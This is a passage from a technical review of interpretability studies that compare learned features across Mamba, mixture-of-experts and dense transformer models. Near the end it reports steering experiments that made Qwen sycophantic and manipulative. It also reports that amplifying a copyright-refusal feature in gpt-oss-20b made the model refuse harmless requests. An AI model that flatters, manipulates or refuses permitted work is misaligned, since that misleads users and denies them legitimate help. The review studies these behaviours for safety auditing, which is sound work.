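| 4454 | 0.32 | table timestamps, slashes in web addresses, hyphens, and some capitalized foreign words |
| 7378 | 0.23 | slashes in web addresses |

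They suggest that features 6888 and 7378 are landmarks that help Mamba reset its state when it reaches a boundary in the text. They call feature 4454 a "junk drawer" and suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated bits of formatting. They say the feature's partner in Pythia responds only to the line break after a time in a table. They present the junk-drawer explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one pair of features.

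The landmark interpretation has a problem whether these features are rare or common. Headings and web addresses make up a small part of Wikipedia's text, so if features 6888 and 7378 fire only there, chance alone would give them scores close to zero. Their scores of 0.34 and 0.23 would then be evidence that Pythia has related features. At equal firing rates, a score of 0.34 means that a feature and its partner each fire on about half of the other's tokens. If features 6888 and 7378 fire much more widely, their scores could be due to chance, but then they wouldn't be specific to headings and web addresses. If the partner were always on, the outliers would be even less remarkable, because they would be the three features that fire least often.

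The junk-drawer example, Mamba feature 4454, doesn't fit its Jaccard similarity of 0.324 very well either. The Jaccard similarity of two features can't exceed the number of tokens the rarer one fires on divided by the number the more common one fires on, so feature 4454 can fire on at most 3.1 times as many tokens as its Pythia partner. But hyphens and slashes are probably far more common in Wikipedia than line breaks after times in tables, so either the Mamba feature doesn't fire on most hyphens and slashes, or the Pythia feature also fires on many other tokens.

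The published examples can't settle this because they show only three of each feature's strongest activations, while the Jaccard similarity counts every activation above zero. All three Pythia examples contain the time 5:00 followed by the start of a Russian city's name, so they may come from a single table.

The study also provides no direct evidence that Mamba's state is responsible. The SAE was attached to the residual stream, which is wider in this Mamba than in this Pythia (768 dimensions versus 512). Researchers could test the reset idea by measuring how much of the old state survives at the landmark tokens, given by $F_a$ in Mamba's update rule. If the state resets there, $F_a$ should drop sharply.

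Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the unequal dictionaries could distort their results in two ways. Pythia's larger dictionary offers more candidates, which can raise the scores, and Mamba's smaller one may combine concepts simply because it has less room. They argue that the combinations in Mamba are too orderly to be caused by a small dictionary, since they mix formatting with other formatting. This argument is weak because a crowded dictionary could just as easily combine rare features that occur in similar places. Training SAEs of equal size on both models, as they recommend, would address the problem much better.

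*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) studies models that process stock-market data rather than language. An earlier version reported that Mamba had 67% more features than a transformer, but Roy, Misra and colleagues now say that none of that version's five main findings, including this one, survives a controlled evaluation. They still compare the two architectures at matched dimensions, but no longer claim that the comparison shows an advantage for Mamba.

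Roy and colleagues also trained an SAE on a Mamba with random weights. They used its features to classify markets as rising, falling or moving sideways. On F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, the untrained model's features scored 0.364 and the trained model's 0.398. The earlier version of the paper had reported 1.00. Neither of the two language studies includes a comparison with an untrained model.

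### What does "5% of features are transferable" mean?

Mohan and colleagues were mainly interested in improving Mamba. They identify what they believe is a bottleneck in layer 20 of Mamba-130M and report that multiplying selected activations there improves performance on several benchmarks. Their comparison of features with a transformer takes up two sentences in an appendix, which give these figures:

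| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Architectural equivalence | 0.57 |
| Activation similarity | 0.78 |
| Functional similarity | 0.23 |
| Transferable features | 5% |

The researchers conclude that features which look similar in the two architectures often encode different information. But the paper doesn't define any of the four measures. Architectural equivalence is not the average of the two similarity scores, which would be 0.51. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers tried to transfer a feature, what counted as success, or how many features would transfer between two transformers.

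The two sentences don't name the transformer either, but Mohan and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that their comparisons use GPT-2 small, trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Mamba-130M was trained on the Pile, which is far larger and more varied, and uses a different tokenizer. Even if the 5% is accurate, it could reflect the training data or the tokenizer as much as the architecture. Nagaraj and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using Pythia, which shares Mamba's tokenizer and was trained on a version of the same data.

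It is also unclear what the researchers count as a feature. Most SAEs have more features than the activation has dimensions, but theirs compresses 768 dimensions into 230 features. If Mamba represents thousands of concepts, each of these features has to combine many of them. The researchers then break the 230 features down further with a dictionary of 512 components, so five percent could mean about 12 features or 26 components. Two compressed dictionaries could easily combine the same concepts in different ways, in which case few features would transfer even between models that represent exactly the same concepts.

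The same appendix reports that 78% of features are preserved across Mamba models of different sizes, and that similarity between sizes ranges from 0.75 to 0.82. These figures could serve as baselines if they used the same measures as the comparison with the transformer. The drop from 78% preserved to 5% transferable would then suggest that architecture matters a great deal. However, the activation similarity of 0.78 would suggest the opposite, because the transformer would be about as similar to Mamba as Mamba models of different sizes are to each other. Without definitions of the measures, we can't tell whether either comparison is valid.

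One experiment in the main text does test what parts of the two models do. Mohan and colleagues disrupted the parts of each model that they associated with factual knowledge, then measured how well it predicted nine kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country. They report perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well:

| Kind of fact | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after | Mamba before | Mamba after |
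|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 121.26 | 79.05 | 40.21 | 231.09 |
| Continent | 66.07 | 36.49 | 35.22 | 51.46 |
| Original network of a programme | 77.06 | 74.41 | 44.60 | 220.37 |
| Position played on a team | 142.04 | 170.06 | 29.68 | 63.08 |

Mamba became worse at predicting all nine kinds. The text gives the increase in perplexity as 394.1%, but that figure matches only the result for original networks. The nine increases average about 198%, which is still large.

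GPT-2's predictions improved for seven of the nine kinds of fact, so the experiment may have missed the parts of the model that store them. The researchers chose parts of Mamba whose activity varies strongly with Δ, a quantity that controls how much each token changes the state and that GPT-2 doesn't have. GPT-2 was also worse than Mamba at predicting all nine kinds of fact before the experiment. The result is consistent with Mamba storing facts in fewer places, as Mohan and colleagues believe, but it doesn't show that a matched pair of features has different effects in the two models.

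For these reasons, the 5% figure is not a usable estimate of how many features Mamba shares with transformers. It only suggests that features can look alike without playing the same role, which other researchers could test.

### Firing together and having the same effect

Two features co-fire if they are active on the same tokens. They are functionally equivalent if changing them has the same effect on what each model does next. Jaccard similarity and correlation measure only co-firing, so a high score doesn't guarantee functional equivalence.

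For example, suppose a transformer and a Mamba each have a feature that fires on every opening bracket and nowhere else, so their Jaccard similarity is 1. Turning off the transformer's feature lowers the probability that the next token is a number by 0.10. Turning off Mamba's feature leaves that probability unchanged but lowers the probability of the word "born" by 0.10. The two features affect different predictions even though they fire on the same tokens.

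Features can also have similar effects without firing on many of the same tokens. Mamba might have a feature that fires on all ten tokens inside a pair of brackets, while the transformer has one that fires only on the last token. Both could make a closing bracket more likely by the same amount on that token. But they would fire together on only one token out of ten, so their Jaccard similarity would be 0.1.

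Both papers could be right if the two architectures have features that fire alike but do different things. An activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23 would fit this explanation, if the names mean what they appear to mean. However, neither paper establishes its half of the explanation. The average correlations of about 0.7 that Wang and colleagues found are much better evidence of co-firing than the 99.98% figure, because they have a seed baseline.

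Interpreting a functional similarity of 0.23 would also require a seed baseline. Bricken and colleagues matched two Arabic-script features across transformers that differed only in seed, and the features' effects also correlated at only 0.23. The two scores may not be comparable, but a low score is clearly possible without a change of architecture.

A better test would start with matched features in Mamba and Pythia. Researchers could turn off each feature in its own model, on the same text, and record how the probability of every next token changes. Since the models share a vocabulary, they could correlate the two lists of changes directly. The test wouldn't require transferring a direction from one model to the other, so the models' different bases wouldn't matter. Repeating it between two Pythia models trained with different seeds would show how much of any difference comes from the architecture.

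Testing whether a feature transfers is harder. Researchers would need to use model stitching to map a decoder vector from Mamba into the transformer, then check whether adding it had the same effect in both models. If the effect differed, the cause might be the stitching map rather than the feature. They could first test the map on features that should work in both models, such as one for a common punctuation mark.

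## How do the features of mixture-of-experts and dense models differ?

Chaudhari and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a small MoE and a small dense model. They classed 82% of its features as shared, 14% as exclusive to the dense model and 4% as exclusive to the MoE, and concluded that the MoE learns fewer but more specialized features. The evidence is weak because the counts depend on how they built the crosscoder and possibly on the scale of the activations. Several other studies suggest that MoE neurons mix fewer concepts than neurons in dense models, but they examine neurons or whole experts and do not match SAE features between models.

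### One crosscoder for two small models

Both models have five layers and use the same number of parameters on each token. Chaudhari and colleagues trained each from scratch for two passes over about a billion tokens, split equally among arXiv papers, code and simple English stories. They also trained the MoE with a load-balancing loss, which pushes the router to use all the experts about equally. The paper doesn't give the number of experts or compare how well the two models predict text.

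The shared features in their first crosscoder had decoder vectors nearly at right angles, as the basis problem would lead us to expect. They took this as a fault and switched to the remedy of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in which some features are tied to one decoder vector for both models and the rest are free to have two. With λ for the penalty on free features and λ′ for the penalty on tied ones, the sparsity part of the loss is

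$$\lambda' \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tied}} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{free}} f_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\right)$$

At a ratio of 0.1, the low end of the 0.1–0.2 range recommended for fine-tuned models, a tied feature with a strength of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 adds 0.1λ to the loss. A free feature of the same strength with two such vectors adds 2λ, which is 20 times as much. Such a low ratio left too many features active, and Chaudhari and colleagues needed one of about 0.7. At that ratio, a tied feature still adds only about a third as much to the loss as a free feature that serves both models.

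They suggest that independently trained models need a stronger penalty on the tied features because their activations differ more. The geometry of tied features suggests a simpler reason, which is that the crosscoder will use them even when they fit badly if the penalty on them is very low. Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1, but the two vectors are at right angles. The single vector that fits both best is their average, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 in each model, half of the total to be explained. A separate decoder vector for each model would leave no error.

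Combining the tied features with BatchTopK gave the best crosscoder, which explained about 87% of the variance in the activations after the third layer. The paper doesn't explain how the ratio of 0.7 still applies under BatchTopK, which normally replaces the penalty. These are the results:

| Group | Features | Share | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% | (reference) |
| Dense-only | 3,226 | 14% | lower than shared |
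| MoE-only | 910 | 4% | higher than shared |

### How much of the 82% is there by design

A tied feature has the same decoder vector in both models, so its two decoder lengths are equal and it always counts as shared. The 18,940 shared features therefore include every tied feature that the crosscoder used. Chaudhari and colleagues tried different numbers of tied features but don't report how many the final version had, so we can't tell how much of the 82% is a result of tying.

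The paper reports that the tied features have a cosine similarity of about 1 between the two models, as their design ensures. The other shared features have lower cosines, and a few are close to −1. Low cosines don't indicate that the concepts differ, but values near −1 are odd because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost never exact opposites. These values may be a side effect of tying. If a tied feature adds a vector to both reconstructions when it belongs only in the dense model's, an untied feature could compensate by adding the same vector for the dense model and subtracting it for the MoE. Together, the two features would represent something found only in the dense model, yet both would count as shared. Nobody has checked whether this happens.

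The number of exclusive features also depends on the cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7. Chaudhari and colleagues did not see the three distinct groups that Lindsey and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, so moving the cut-offs would reclassify some features.

### Could the scale of the activations explain the imbalance?

The dense model has 3.5 times as many exclusive features as the MoE. The paper doesn't mention bringing the two models' activations to a common scale. Without that step, an imbalance could arise even if the models represented the same things.

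Suppose the dense model's activations, and therefore its decoder vectors, are scaled up by 25%. A feature counts as dense-only if its decoder vector in the MoE is less than 60% as long as in the dense model. After scaling, this includes every feature whose MoE vector was originally less than 75% as long as its dense vector. A feature now counts as MoE-only only if its dense vector was originally less than 48% as long as its MoE vector. If the dense activations were scaled up by 67%, features that matter equally to both models would start to count as dense-only.

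A difference in activation scale would also affect what the crosscoder learns, because it minimizes squared error. If the dense model's activations are 25% longer than the MoE's, the same relative error adds 1.25² ≈ 1.56 times as much to the loss, so training would give more of the dictionary to the dense model. MoE activations may be shorter because the router multiplies each expert's output by a weight that is usually below 1, although the experts could learn to compensate.

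Rescaling the activations and retraining the crosscoder would test this. The study also lacks a seed baseline. If a crosscoder trained on two dense models with different seeds also found several times as many exclusive features in one as in the other, the imbalance in this study would be little evidence of a difference due to architecture.

### Are the MoE's features more specialized?

Chaudhari and colleagues describe the MoE's features as more specialized and the dense model's as more general, but the firing rates suggest the opposite. We would expect specialized features to fire less often, as a feature for legal argument normally fires less often than one for legal text. In this crosscoder, the MoE-only features fire more often than shared ones and the dense-only features fire less often.

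Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that a crowded dictionary can make exclusive features merge concepts and fire more often. This could explain the MoE-only features, but not why the dense-only features behave differently. Perhaps the crosscoder had too few MoE-only features, so each had to cover more concepts.

However, a feature that fires often can still have one clear meaning. For example, a feature for "this is a children's story" would fire on a third of this training text. Some MoE-only features might just indicate which expert processed the token. If the MoE had eight experts and chose two per token, a feature for one expert would fire on about a quarter of all tokens and have no counterpart in the dense model. Comparing the features' activations with the router's choices would show whether they do.

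Chaudhari and colleagues show that a crosscoder can find features that help reconstruct the activations of both an MoE and a dense model, but they don't show what the remaining features represent. Reading the text on which the features fire would help most with this, and they leave that to future work.

### Why an MoE might need less superposition

A neuron is called monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, and the structure of an MoE gives a reason to expect less superposition. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that an MoE layer gives exactly the same output as one very wide feed-forward layer that contains the neurons of all the experts, each multiplied by its expert's router weight. In this wide layer, the neurons of the experts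 that the router didn't choose are all zero.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts of 768 neurons each in every layer, or 98,304 neurons per layer. The router chooses eight experts per token, so at most 6,144 of those neurons can be active. The dense Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons per layer and uses them all on every token. The mixture-of-experts model therefore has about ten times as many neurons per layer for representing concepts, but fewer neurons that can interfere with each other on any one token.

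Yang and colleagues tested whether width and sparsity matter by training small dense transformers on records of chess games, where the state of the board provides a known set of concepts. They scored each model by how well its best neurons identified properties of the board. A model with wide layers scored 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE trained on a narrower model, at a similar total number of parameters. But they warn that ordinary MoEs are not ideal, because most neurons inside a chosen expert are still active and the router learns to improve predictions rather than to separate concepts.

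### Superposition in toy models

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extends the toy models of Elhage and colleagues to MoEs. The models still compress a list of known features into fewer dimensions and then recover it, but a router now sends each input to one or more experts, each with its own small set of dimensions.

In one comparison, a dense model had to compress 20 features into six dimensions, while an MoE had three experts with two dimensions each. The dense model represented ten features and the MoE represented eight. Any two features could interfere in the dense model, but only features within the same expert could interfere in the MoE.

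They then measured features per dimension in larger models with 100 input features and 20 dimensions in total:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\, \frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of dimensions per expert, $k$ is the number of experts chosen, and $p_e$ describes how often the router uses expert $e$. The term $\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the expert's feature vectors. A fully represented feature has a length of about 1, so the sum is roughly the number of features in that expert. A score above 1 means superposition. The dense model scored highest, and the score fell as the number of experts rose from 4 to 10 to 20.

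The trend across the MoEs may be partly an artifact, because the paper defines $p_e$ in two ways that are not equivalent. If $p_e$ is the probability that the router chooses the expert, the probabilities add up to $k$ across experts, and dividing by $k$ is correct. If $p_e$ is the expert's average weight after routing, the weights already add up to 1, and dividing by $k$ makes the score too low. The models with 4, 10 and 20 experts used $k$ = 1, 2 and 5, so the error would grow with the number of experts. It would not affect the comparison between the dense model and the 4-expert MoE, because the two definitions agree when $k$ = 1.

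These MoEs reconstructed their inputs less accurately than the dense model at every level of sparsity because they used less superposition, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The dense model represented more features than it had dimensions, while the MoEs tended to represent only about one per dimension.

This result does not readily explain the larger number of dense-only features in the crosscoder study, because the toy comparison held *total* size equal and the crosscoder study held *active* size equal. When Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson matched active size instead, the extra experts gave the MoE more room. With two features and one dimension, the dense model dropped the second feature when both were often active, and the MoE was much more likely to keep it. If anything, this suggests that an MoE should have more features than a dense model of the same active size,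 the reverse of what the crosscoder found.

The toy models have no attention, their features are independent of each other, and the results may not carry over to real language models.

### Probing the neurons of real experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested the idea on six MoEs and six dense models using *k*-sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to recognize a concept from only *k* neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model probably has a monosemantic neuron for that concept. If accuracy improves a lot as *k* rises, the concept is spread over many neurons.

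The test covered 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX concepts such as superscripts, 20 code concepts such as loops, and 10 simple properties of text such as containing a digit. It used 5,000 tokens for each concept, half of them examples of it. The classifier used the *k* neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples. It was trained on three quarters of the tokens and tested on the rest. This was repeated for every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoEs, with *k* from 1 to 64, and the best result was kept.

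The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true examples found, and the paper shows them only in charts. MoEs scored higher than dense models in nearly every comparison. The gap was largest for single neurons, where MoEs were often close to their best possible score. MoEs that use a smaller share of their experts scored higher than other MoEs. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of its 128 experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses two of its eight.

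The study's design favors MoEs, partly because each score is the best result from any expert in an MoE or any layer in a dense model, and MoEs have far more experts than dense models have layers. OLMoE-1B-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 16 layers of 64 experts, so each of its scores is the best of up to 1,024 results, compared with 32 for the dense OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers.

The other problem concerns which tokens Herbst and colleagues used. They tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and the paper doesn't mention restoring the balance between examples and non-examples afterwards. Suppose the router sends an expert mostly digits, so that 90% of its test tokens contain one. A classifier that answers "digit" every time is then correct on 90% of its answers and finds every digit, which gives

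$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 1}{0.9 + 1} \approx 0.95$$

A classifier that always answers yes would score 0.67 on the balanced tokens used for dense models. Choosing the best expert also tends to select experts whose token samples are unbalanced. A high score could therefore reflect how the router sorts tokens rather than a monosemantic neuron. This would happen more often in models with many selective experts. Reporting this classifier's score for each expert would show how serious the problem is.

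The comparison between OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B is meant to show that the MoE's advantage doesn't come from having more total parameters. The dense model uses about seven times as many parameters per token, but the MoE still scored higher. However, *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), which also compares this pair, reports that OLMo-7B was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and OLMoE-1B-7B on 5 trillion, with more code and mathematics. More than half of the 58 concepts concern code or LaTeX, so the training data could account for some of the gap.

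The probing results are reasonable evidence that, after routing, MoEs separate simple concepts more cleanly than dense models, but weaker evidence that their individual neurons are more monosemantic. The results also don't show whether the two kinds of model have the same features, because a concept spread over 50 neurons in a dense model could exactly match a single neuron in an MoE.

### A result that points the other way

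In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found an ordinary MoE harder to interpret than a dense model. They trained both models, each with 19 layers, on 10 billion tokens of science and code, using roughly equal computation per token. They then examined the vector that each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, one coordinate at a time.

A language model described each coordinate from 20 passages where it was strongly active, then rated how well the description fitted 20 new passages. To penalize vague descriptions, Mankash and colleagues also rated a description borrowed from another coordinate. If the right description scores $r$ and the borrowed one $q$, the coordinate's specificity is $(r-q)/(1-q)$:

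| Model | Right description | Borrowed description | Specificity | Specificity after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |

This is compatible with the probing study, because Herbst and colleagues looked at the neurons inside each expert, whereas these coordinates belong to the sum of the experts' outputs. The coordinates use the residual stream's axes, which are arbitrary, so it makes sense that a random rotation changed little in either model. The MoE also scored lower than the dense model after rotation, so its lower specificity doesn't depend on how concepts line up with the axes. Descriptions of its coordinates were more interchangeable, perhaps because many of the coordinates respond to the same broad patterns.

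The result comes from one copy of each model, and the MoE is unusual because each layer has 768 tiny experts and the router selects 38 of them. Mankash and colleagues also trained SAEs at the same place in the dense model, which raised its specificity to 0.489. They trained SAEs on their own new design, in which each expert writes to separate coordinates, but not on the ordinary MoE. We therefore don't know whether an SAE would remove the difference between the ordinary MoE and the dense model.

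### Where to attach an SAE in an MoE

Several groups have now trained SAEs on large open MoEs, but at different points, and features from different points answer different questions.

The residual stream is the natural place to compare an MoE model with a dense one, but it also contains everything that attention and earlier layers have added. If the MoE layer changes the stream only slightly, the two models can share most residual features even if their feed-forward layers do very different things.

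The router's input is the residual stream just before the experts act, usually after a rescaling step. Features found there can help explain why the router chose certain experts, but they can't show what those experts computed. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used SAE features to predict routing in OLMoE-1B-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, the predictions reached an average F1 of 0.73, better than predictions based on token identity.

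Training an SAE on a single expert's output isolates what that expert does, but the SAE is trained only on the tokens routed to that expert. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives 6.25% of tokens, so a feature that fires on 10% of the expert's tokens fires on about 0.6% of all tokens. The 10% rate therefore can't be compared directly with the firing rate of a feature in a dense model. If several experts handle the same concept, their SAEs may each learn a feature for it, which would inflate the MoE's feature count.

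The combined output of the experts avoids both problems and corresponds to the output of a dense feed-forward layer. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs there on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features each. Because the combined output is a weighted sum, they could divide each feature's strength exactly among the experts:

$$f_i = b_i + \sum_{e} p_e\,\left(w_i \cdot E_e\right)$$

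Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder weight vector, $b_i$ is its bias, $E_e$ is the output of expert $e$ and $p_e$ is its router weight. Suppose the router gives two experts weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their outputs score 5 and 1 on the feature. They contribute 3.0 and 0.4, so the first expert supplies 88% of the total even though it has only 60% of the router weight.

Zhuo and colleagues found this kind of concentration throughout. In layer 30, the largest router weight averaged 0.23, but the largest contribution to a feature averaged 0.51. For 62% of that layer's features, only one of the 128 experts supplied at least a fifth of the contributions on average. Some experts had recognizable subjects, such as Java code, web pages, or geography and weather.

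### Specialized experts don't imply specialized features

An expert and a feature are different units, so these results don't necessarily show that MoEs learn more specialized features. For example, an expert for Java could write to residual-stream features that a dense model also has. The MoE would compute those features within that expert, while the dense model would compute them with neurons spread throughout its feed-forward layer.

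Researchers also disagree about how specialized the experts are. Herbst and colleagues describe them as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert and use it to pick out text on which the expert was active. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for always answering yes. But they drew both the labels and the positive examples from the text on which each expert was most active, so a label could miss the expert's other functions.

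Lasy and colleagues argue instead that each expert handles a collection of unrelated topics. They took the 20 features that best predicted the use of each expert and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert that handles one topic should have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17 groups. The averages were 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B, so the experts were more coherent than chance but still covered many topics.

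The method probably exaggerates the variety within each expert. Each feature could belong to only one expert, so an expert could lose some of its most typical features to others. With 50 groups, a Java expert's features for comments, imports and variable names might also count as three subjects. But a short label based on an expert's strongest examples is likely to make it look more specialized than it is, so its actual degree of specialization is probably between what the two approaches suggest.

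### Public SAEs that could support a direct comparison

Wang and colleagues matched features between separately trained SAEs for Mamba and Pythia, but none of these studies does the same for an MoE and a dense model. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to compare gpt-oss-20b with a dense model, but the two models differ in much more than architecture.

The SAEs needed for a better comparison are already public. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, five dense and two MoE. The dense Qwen3-1.7B and the MoE Qwen3-30B-A3B both have a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, and both have SAEs with about 32,000 features, 50 of which are active per token. Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B form a second pair with the same settings. Matching features within either pair by when they fire would therefore avoid the unequal dictionaries that complicated the comparison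 by Nagaraj and colleagues.

The models in each pair still differ greatly in size. The larger MoEs may have features that a small dense model lacks only because they can store more. Comparing Qwen3-1.7B with the dense Qwen3-8B would roughly show how much size matters, although the 8B model's SAEs have twice as many features. The MoEs also have more layers (48 against 28 in the first pair), so a search through every layer would need to account for the extra candidate features.

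## Do the differences between large open-weight models come from architecture or from training?

The most striking differences that crosscoders have found between large open-weight models probably come from training. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two Chinese models, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Architecture seems unlikely to produce either. But the study can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training, because no two models in it had the same training. It also doesn't measure how much the models share, because the researchers fixed the number of exclusive features in advance.

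### A crosscoder with reserved places

A standard crosscoder favours shared features when its dictionary is too small for everything the two models represent. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) counters this by reserving places for exclusive features. Before training, the researchers divide the dictionary into three partitions: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for features that both models can use. Each model's reconstruction uses only its own partition and the shared one:

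$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i(x)\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i(x)\, d_i^B$$

The loss is the sum of the two models' squared reconstruction errors, as in a standard crosscoder, plus an auxiliary term that revives features that have stopped firing by training them on whatever the active features failed to reconstruct. BatchTopK replaces an L1 penalty. A feature in $I_A$ has a decoder vector of exactly zero in model B, and its strength depends only on model A's activations. Errors in reconstructing model B therefore never affect it, so training does not push it to become shared.

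Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts, about 5% of which were exclusive to one model or the other. They applied a random linear map and a shift to model B's concept vectors to imitate two models with unrelated axes. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with some features tied between the models, the remedy Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts.

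The DFC also usually produced more false positives. Some features in the exclusive partitions represented shared concepts, and others represented no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these errors because they want the method for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

False positives are likely because shared concepts that don't fit in the shared partition can take up exclusive features. Suppose two models share 200 concepts and each has one concept the other lacks. A dictionary with 90 shared features and five exclusive features per model can't fit all 200 in its shared partition. Each exclusive partition could use one feature for the model's own concept and the other four for shared concepts that didn't fit. Four of each model's five "exclusive" features would then represent concepts that both models have.

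### The models and the training data

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two pairs of models. The first pair was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, both dense transformers. The second pair was gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a dense model that DeepSeek made by training the base version of Qwen3-8B on text from its much larger R1 model.

For each pair, they trained a DFC on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle of the two models, using equal amounts of web text and chatbot conversations. Each dictionary had 131,072 features, with an average of 200 active per token. They reserved 5% of the features (about 6,550) for each model and left the other 90% shared. They also brought the activations to a common scale, which avoids one possible cause of the imbalance that Chaudhari and colleagues found between their dense model and their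 MoE.

Because the models in each pair have different tokenizers, the researchers aligned their activations using semantic window expansion. Where two tokens don't cover the same text, the algorithm extends the shorter piece until both match, then takes the activation at the last token of each. This worked for more than 99% of the texts they checked.

### Evidence that the shared features correspond

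An exclusive feature is weak evidence of a difference between the models if the crosscoder has failed to match the features they share. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the matching by transferring a behaviour from Llama to Qwen. They started with a direction in Llama's activations, found without the crosscoder, that makes the model sycophantic, or too quick to flatter and agree with users.

To translate it, they picked the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity with the sycophancy direction. They then averaged the Qwen decoder vectors of the same ten features, weighting each by its cosine $w_i$:

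$$v^{Qwen} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^{Qwen}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

They rescaled the result to the length of the original vector and added it to Qwen's residual stream as it generated text, a technique called steering. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. No single feature in the dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction, so the method wasn't just copying an existing sycophancy feature.

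This is good evidence that those ten features have similar effects in both models, which matching firing patterns alone could not show. It is weaker evidence about the other 118,000 or so shared features. It also consists of example responses rather than success rates, and a control using ten random shared features would have made it stronger. Directions for "evil" and for making up facts transferred too, though the evil direction made Llama's responses nihilistic and Qwen's manipulative.

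### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken also wanted a check on exclusive features that didn't depend on the crosscoder. Their exclusivity score uses model stitching and works as follows:

1. Train an affine map from one model's activations to the other's.
2. Use the map to translate a feature's decoder vector into the other model's space.
3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
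4. Ask Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the two models' changes in behaviour are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 1 means the feature steers both models in the same direction, and a score of 5 means its effect doesn't transfer at all. Features without a clear effect in their own model get no score.

One test compared 500 features sampled from each of the DFC's exclusive partitions for Llama and Qwen with the 500 most skewed features for each model in a standard crosscoder. The DFC's features scored 5 more often and 1 less often. Shared features had nearly identical scores in the two crosscoders, so the DFC seems better at finding features that resist transfer.

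But a feature can resist transfer without being absent from the other model. In a random sample of features that scored 5, those exclusive to Llama included descriptions of hiking trails and references to severe winter weather, while those exclusive to Qwen included leap-year calculations and terms from Django, a tool for building websites. Both models must represent these subjects in some form. In one published example, a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama describe a floating resort, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". This looks more like a failed translation than evidence that Qwen lacks the concept.

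The translation formula may be part of the problem. The paper gives it as $d' = Wd + b$, where $W$ and $b$ come from the stitching map. The offset $b$, which is correct for mapping activations, should not be applied to directions. Adding $d$ to an activation $x$ changes the mapped activation from $Wx + b$ to $Wx + Wd + b$, so the counterpart of $d$ is $Wd$. If the code follows the published formula, every translated vector contains the same irrelevant offset $b$.

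Three of the five published examples fit this suspicion. In each, Qwen drifts into repetitive text about "the user", even though the three features have different subjects. Alternatively, any strong enough vector might disrupt Qwen in this way. Repeating the test without the offset would show which explanation is right.

### The features that changed behaviour

From the thousands of exclusive features, Jiralerspong and Bricken picked out a few with clear effects:

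| Feature | Model | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Qwen3 and the DeepSeek model | Amplifying it produces pro-government statements; suppressing it produces more open answers on topics such as Tiananmen Square |
| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 | Amplifying it produces claims of American superiority; suppressing it has no notable effect |
| Copyright refusal | gpt-oss-20b | Amplifying it causes refusals of harmless requests; suppressing it makes the model attempt copyrighted text, most of which it invents |
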